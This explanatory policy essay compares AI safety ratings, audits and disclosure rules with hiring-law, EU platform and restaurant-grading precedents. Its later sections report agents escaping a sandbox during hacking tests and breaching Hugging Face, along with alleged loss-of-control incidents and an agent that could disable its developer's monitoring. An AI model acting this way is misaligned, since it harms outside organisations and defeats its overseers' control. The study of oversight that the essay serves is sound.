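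Sustainability researchers Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against standardising ESG ratings because it would entrench an imperfect measure, make it easier for firms to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. They also think the existing ratings contain useful information despite the noise. But changing the method often makes scores hard to compare over time, as it did for Wan and colleagues in 2025.

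A reasonable compromise is to keep a few core indicators fixed for several years and let auditors choose additional checks that companies can't predict. It also helps to pair indicators so that gaming one worsens the result on the other. A company that publishes a thin report to meet a deadline would score well on days to publication but badly on STREAM, the checklist for describing biological and chemical tests. A company that improves its compliance by deleting demanding promises would get a lower rating for its framework.

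### A single grade or a table

The main advantage of a single grade is that people notice and remember it. Wang and colleagues cite research on a similar index, which rates how technology companies respect users' rights. The research found that the index's clear and newsworthy results helped campaigners. A grade may also suit a customer who has to choose between ten suppliers without time to study them. But journalists can also use more detailed results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with the finding about weakened pledges and gave the grades afterwards.

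The main disadvantage of an average is that a strength in one area can hide a weakness in another. Anthropic's C+ includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, but publishing information does not make up for lacking a plan to control the technology. An average can also barely change when something important does. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later. In between, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which one reviewer said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the institute had also added indicators.

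Even the letter grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below a C+ (2.3), and the institute lists it as a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

A table avoids these problems but requires more from the reader. The two invented companies might look like this:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness of promises | Weak | Strong |
| Commitments audited | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
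| Assurance level | AAL-1 | AAL-2 |
| Material deviations | 2 found, 2 fixed | 1 found, 1 fixed |
| Days from release to report | 0 | 9 |
| Text redacted | 1% | 12%, which the auditor judged immaterial |
| Incidents reported on time | 2 of 2 | 27 of 30 |

A looks better on punctuality, openness and incidents, but its auditor accepted most of the company's statements without checking them, and a developer that finds only two incidents in a year may not be searching thoroughly. B made stronger promises and let its auditor check them more thoroughly, but it was late in releasing its report and disclosing three incidents, and four of its promises remain unaudited. A regulator with this table could ask A how it searches for incidents and B which four promises its auditor didn't check. If those four include the promise to protect model weights from theft, B's lead on strictness means much less.

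## Do audits and disclosure change what companies do?

Auditors have examined too few AI developers to measure whether audits change developers' behavior. Better evidence comes from fields where audits or disclosure became compulsory years ago. In the Gujarat experiment, more honest audits reduced pollution, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory action. The results are weaker or more disputed for hiring software, social media platforms and restaurants.

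### New York's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination cases.

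For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, J. Nathan Matias and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The students couldn't tell whether the employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may believe that its recruiters rely on its tool too little for the law to apply. Suppose that five employers out of 100 post an audit, and that an outsider can see only those five audits. If ten employers use a tool that the law covers, five of the 95 that post nothing (5%) are violating it. If 60 use one, 55 of the 95 (58%) are.

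The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools are fair, or that employers with bad results decided the law didn't cover their tools and published nothing. The law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly in an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of AI auditing, points out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

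In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city agency that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DiNapoli's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. Like the students, the agency had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The agency has since agreed to adopt most of DiNapoli's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

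A missing model report in California is similarly ambiguous, because usually only the developer knows whether a model's training passed the legal threshold. A public list of the developers and models the law covers would remove most of that doubt.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission designates and lists every online platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so anyone can see whether an audit is missing. Each designated service must hire an independent auditor every year to assess its compliance. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the standard these audits must meet, "a reasonable level of assurance". This requirement is stricter than the one in Illinois, where the law sets no assurance level for audits of AI developers.

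*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the DSA article that requires the auditor to give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt a written response. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken. It must send the audit report and its response to the regulators, and publish both within three months of receiving the audit report.

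The overall opinion is less informative than it looks, because a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes it negative. If a platform had 50 obligations and a 98% chance of passing each one independently, it would have a 64% chance of a negative opinion. A platform that fails one minor duty gets the same result as one that fails 20 important ones. Readers therefore need the conclusion on each obligation, just as readers of an Illinois audit will need the list of deviations.

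Auditors can also decline to give an opinion if they explain why. In the first round of reports, from late 2024, some auditors declined to assess obligations that the Commission was already investigating. That may have been prudent, but it meant their reports left out some of the matters of greatest public interest.

A few firms did much of the auditing. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists EY's audits of Google Search, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that EY also audited Facebook and Instagram, and that KPMG audited TikTok. If EY interpreted a duty too leniently, it could repeat the mistake across many of the largest platforms.

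The timing of the Commission's enforcement suggests that the audits did little to prompt it. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, TikTok and Meta between December 2023 and May 2024, before the first audit reports appeared. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading account verification, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The Commission had published preliminary findings on all three issues in July 2024. Audits may still have given officials evidence, or led platforms to fix problems before anyone complained, but neither effect would appear in the list of fines.

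### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known success of compulsory disclosure. In January 1998, after a television report on filthy kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving each restaurant a grade card for its window at its next hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results.

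Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They compared each restaurant's hygiene scores before and after it received a grade card, adjusting for changes in the scoring rules. Scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where restaurants had to display the card, and by 3.25 points where display was voluntary. The difference may be small because restaurants in the voluntary areas expected display to become mandatory, so it doesn't show that a standard format matters more than compulsion. Those restaurants also couldn't avoid inspection or write their own grade, whereas AI developers can do both when reporting is voluntary.

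Customers responded too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, revenue rose 5.7% at A-grade restaurants that had to display their cards, rose 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell 1% at C-grade ones. For an average restaurant, an A was worth almost $15,000 a year.

The most important result was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Inspection scores could have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie used the hospital data to show that kitchens had really become cleaner.

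Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result does not hold up. They collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009 and learned that Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak in the years before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect".

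In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. Admissions did fall relative to the rest of California, but they conceded that the difference was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the outbreak explains both this pattern and why the fall began four years before grading did.

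Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Without the hospital result, though, higher scores are much weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003, but either better hygiene or generous inspectors could explain the increase. In an earlier study of New York, Ho concluded that inspectors varied too much for the grades to be reliable and that grading had distorted the city's use of its enforcement resources.

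Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited a reported fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Nobody had rechecked that finding for 16 years. Lawmakers who now copy California's AI law could make the same mistake unless someone measures what the law achieves.

### When disclosure works

Customers in Los Angeles could understand the grade at a glance. They saw it just before deciding where to eat, and there was usually another restaurant nearby. Restaurants could often improve their grade cheaply, by keeping food at the right temperature or cleaning a toilet.

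Timing and presentation matter even when the information stays the same. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced these intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one.

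AI developers meet these conditions only in part. Few customers could judge a model's safety from its system card, although the Future of Life Institute's letter grades come close to the card in the window. A person can switch chatbots in minutes, but a bank that has built its customer service on one company's model may need months to test another. Several developers sell models of similar ability, but customers can't choose one with an A for safety, because the institute's best overall grade is a C+.

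People also want different things from an AI model. Leslie made a similar point about American health insurers in an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). One patient wants the cheapest plan and another the best care, so a single grade would not mean the same thing to both. Insurers might also change their behaviour to get a better grade, even where its criteria were wrong for them.

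The greatest difference between restaurant hygiene grades and AI safety disclosures is who bears the risk. Diners who ignore a C grade may get food poisoning, so they have a selfish reason to care about hygiene. The severe risks in AI developers' safety frameworks fall largely on people who never bought the product, so even perfectly informed customers might choose a cheaper or more capable model. Disclosure about these risks therefore has to reach somebody with the power and motive to act on those people's behalf.

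### What came out about the Hugging Face hack

Hugging Face was such a third party when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in the summer of 2026. It could not have protected itself by reading a system card and choosing another supplier.

| Date | What came out | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems | The public |
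| July 21 | OpenAI said that its own models were responsible | The public; OpenAI also contacted law enforcement and other authorities |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators published separate findings | The public, with redactions |
| September 30 | OpenAI said it had sent incident notices to 100 third parties | The affected organisations got the notices; the public got the number |
| November 16 | California alleged more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents, of which it had publicly disclosed 27 | The public, through a lawsuit |

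No audit or legally required report uncovered the hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. If Hugging Face had missed it, outsiders might have learned of it much later or not at all. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes only after OpenAI's announcement. Other developers reported none, which was as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York, because they may have had no escapes, failed to notice them or decided not to mention them.

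Commentators disagree on why SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. They think the harder question is whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Their reading fits the law's wording better, but they too doubt that the law applied. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to give the state little more than a date and a short summary.

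In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what the public still did not know, including how quickly OpenAI had noticed the breach, how secure the test environment had been and whether there had been earlier warnings. According to Washenko (2026) in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's August report set out the failures behind the hack. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the hack mainly as a security issue, and later understood that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Under a law that required one early report and no update, OpenAI would have reported only the first explanation.

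The notices to third parties may matter more than the public reports. An organisation that doesn't know an AI agent got past its security can't repair the damage, demand compensation or sue.

### Who acted, and with what power

State attorneys general were the first officials with legal power to respond. In August, 15 of them sent a letter asking OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and pause the tests that had led to the hack until it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group. The letter could not compel OpenAI to do any of this. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer protection laws. These general laws could be used immediately, whereas it was unclear whether the laws written for frontier AI applied.

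When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement gives California an additional source of power over OpenAI that it lacks over most other developers.

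Federal action has been slower. In early October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, members of Congress proposed a Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a separate bill requiring independent security audits.

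Courts can order a company to change its practices, which regulators often cannot do alone. In California's lawsuit, such an order is probably a more serious threat to OpenAI than a fine. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant (80 × $2,500), which would be negligible for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways and reach far larger sums. The lawsuit also lets the state demand internal documents, although a settlement could keep many of them secret.

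A victim can also sue, but must usually prove that the developer was careless and that this caused a measurable loss. Good audit records would help the victim prove carelessness, but they might also help the developer show that it took reasonable precautions. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. In August, Delangue called for a law that would require AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

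Customers can leave, but the hack gave them little reason to. It did not make ChatGPT work any worse, and the model mainly responsible was a research model they could not buy. A better option for large customers is to write conditions into their contracts, such as prompt notice of incidents and the right to see audit results, though small customers have to accept the standard terms.

Insurers can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. For example, cyber insurers commonly ask clients to protect accounts with more than a password. But the savings may be too small to pay for an audit. Suppose an insurer covers $100 million of losses and an audit convinces it that the yearly chance of a total loss is 0.5% instead of 1%. The expected loss falls from $1 million to $500,000, so the audit can save the developer about $500,000 a year in premiums. An audit at AAL-2 costs at least twice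 that. Insurers also have no reason to check a developer's safeguards if they cover none of the damage, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

Investors can sell their shares, refuse new money or vote against directors. They have good reason to do so if a safety failure threatens sales or invites regulation, but much less if it harms only people outside the company. Safety measures can also appeal to investors for reasons other than safety. After OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an expert cited by Fortune (2026) thought the request could reassure regulators and investors but also hinder competitors.

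The board has the most direct power, since it can stop a project or dismiss the chief executive, but it depends on managers for most of its information. The White House accord is meant to reduce this dependence by sending auditors' findings to a board committee, but the same directors are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI changed some of its conduct. By late August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. These steps slowed the company down, which makes them more convincing than a new promise. But smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI chose when to start and end the pause. It released its Astra models in September.

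OpenAI also asked for SB 53 to cover models during training and testing. Its proposal would require developers to monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. That requirement would cover the Hugging Face hack, but apparently not an agent that disables its own developer's monitoring without touching another company. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, even if nobody has been harmed. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models for such conduct if California left the law unchanged.

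Duball reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them said they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the review of the hack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Outsiders cannot judge who is right, but other employees may now tell auditors less. A written rule on what staff may share with an auditor, agreed before the audit starts, would protect both the company's secrets and the people the auditor needs to interview.
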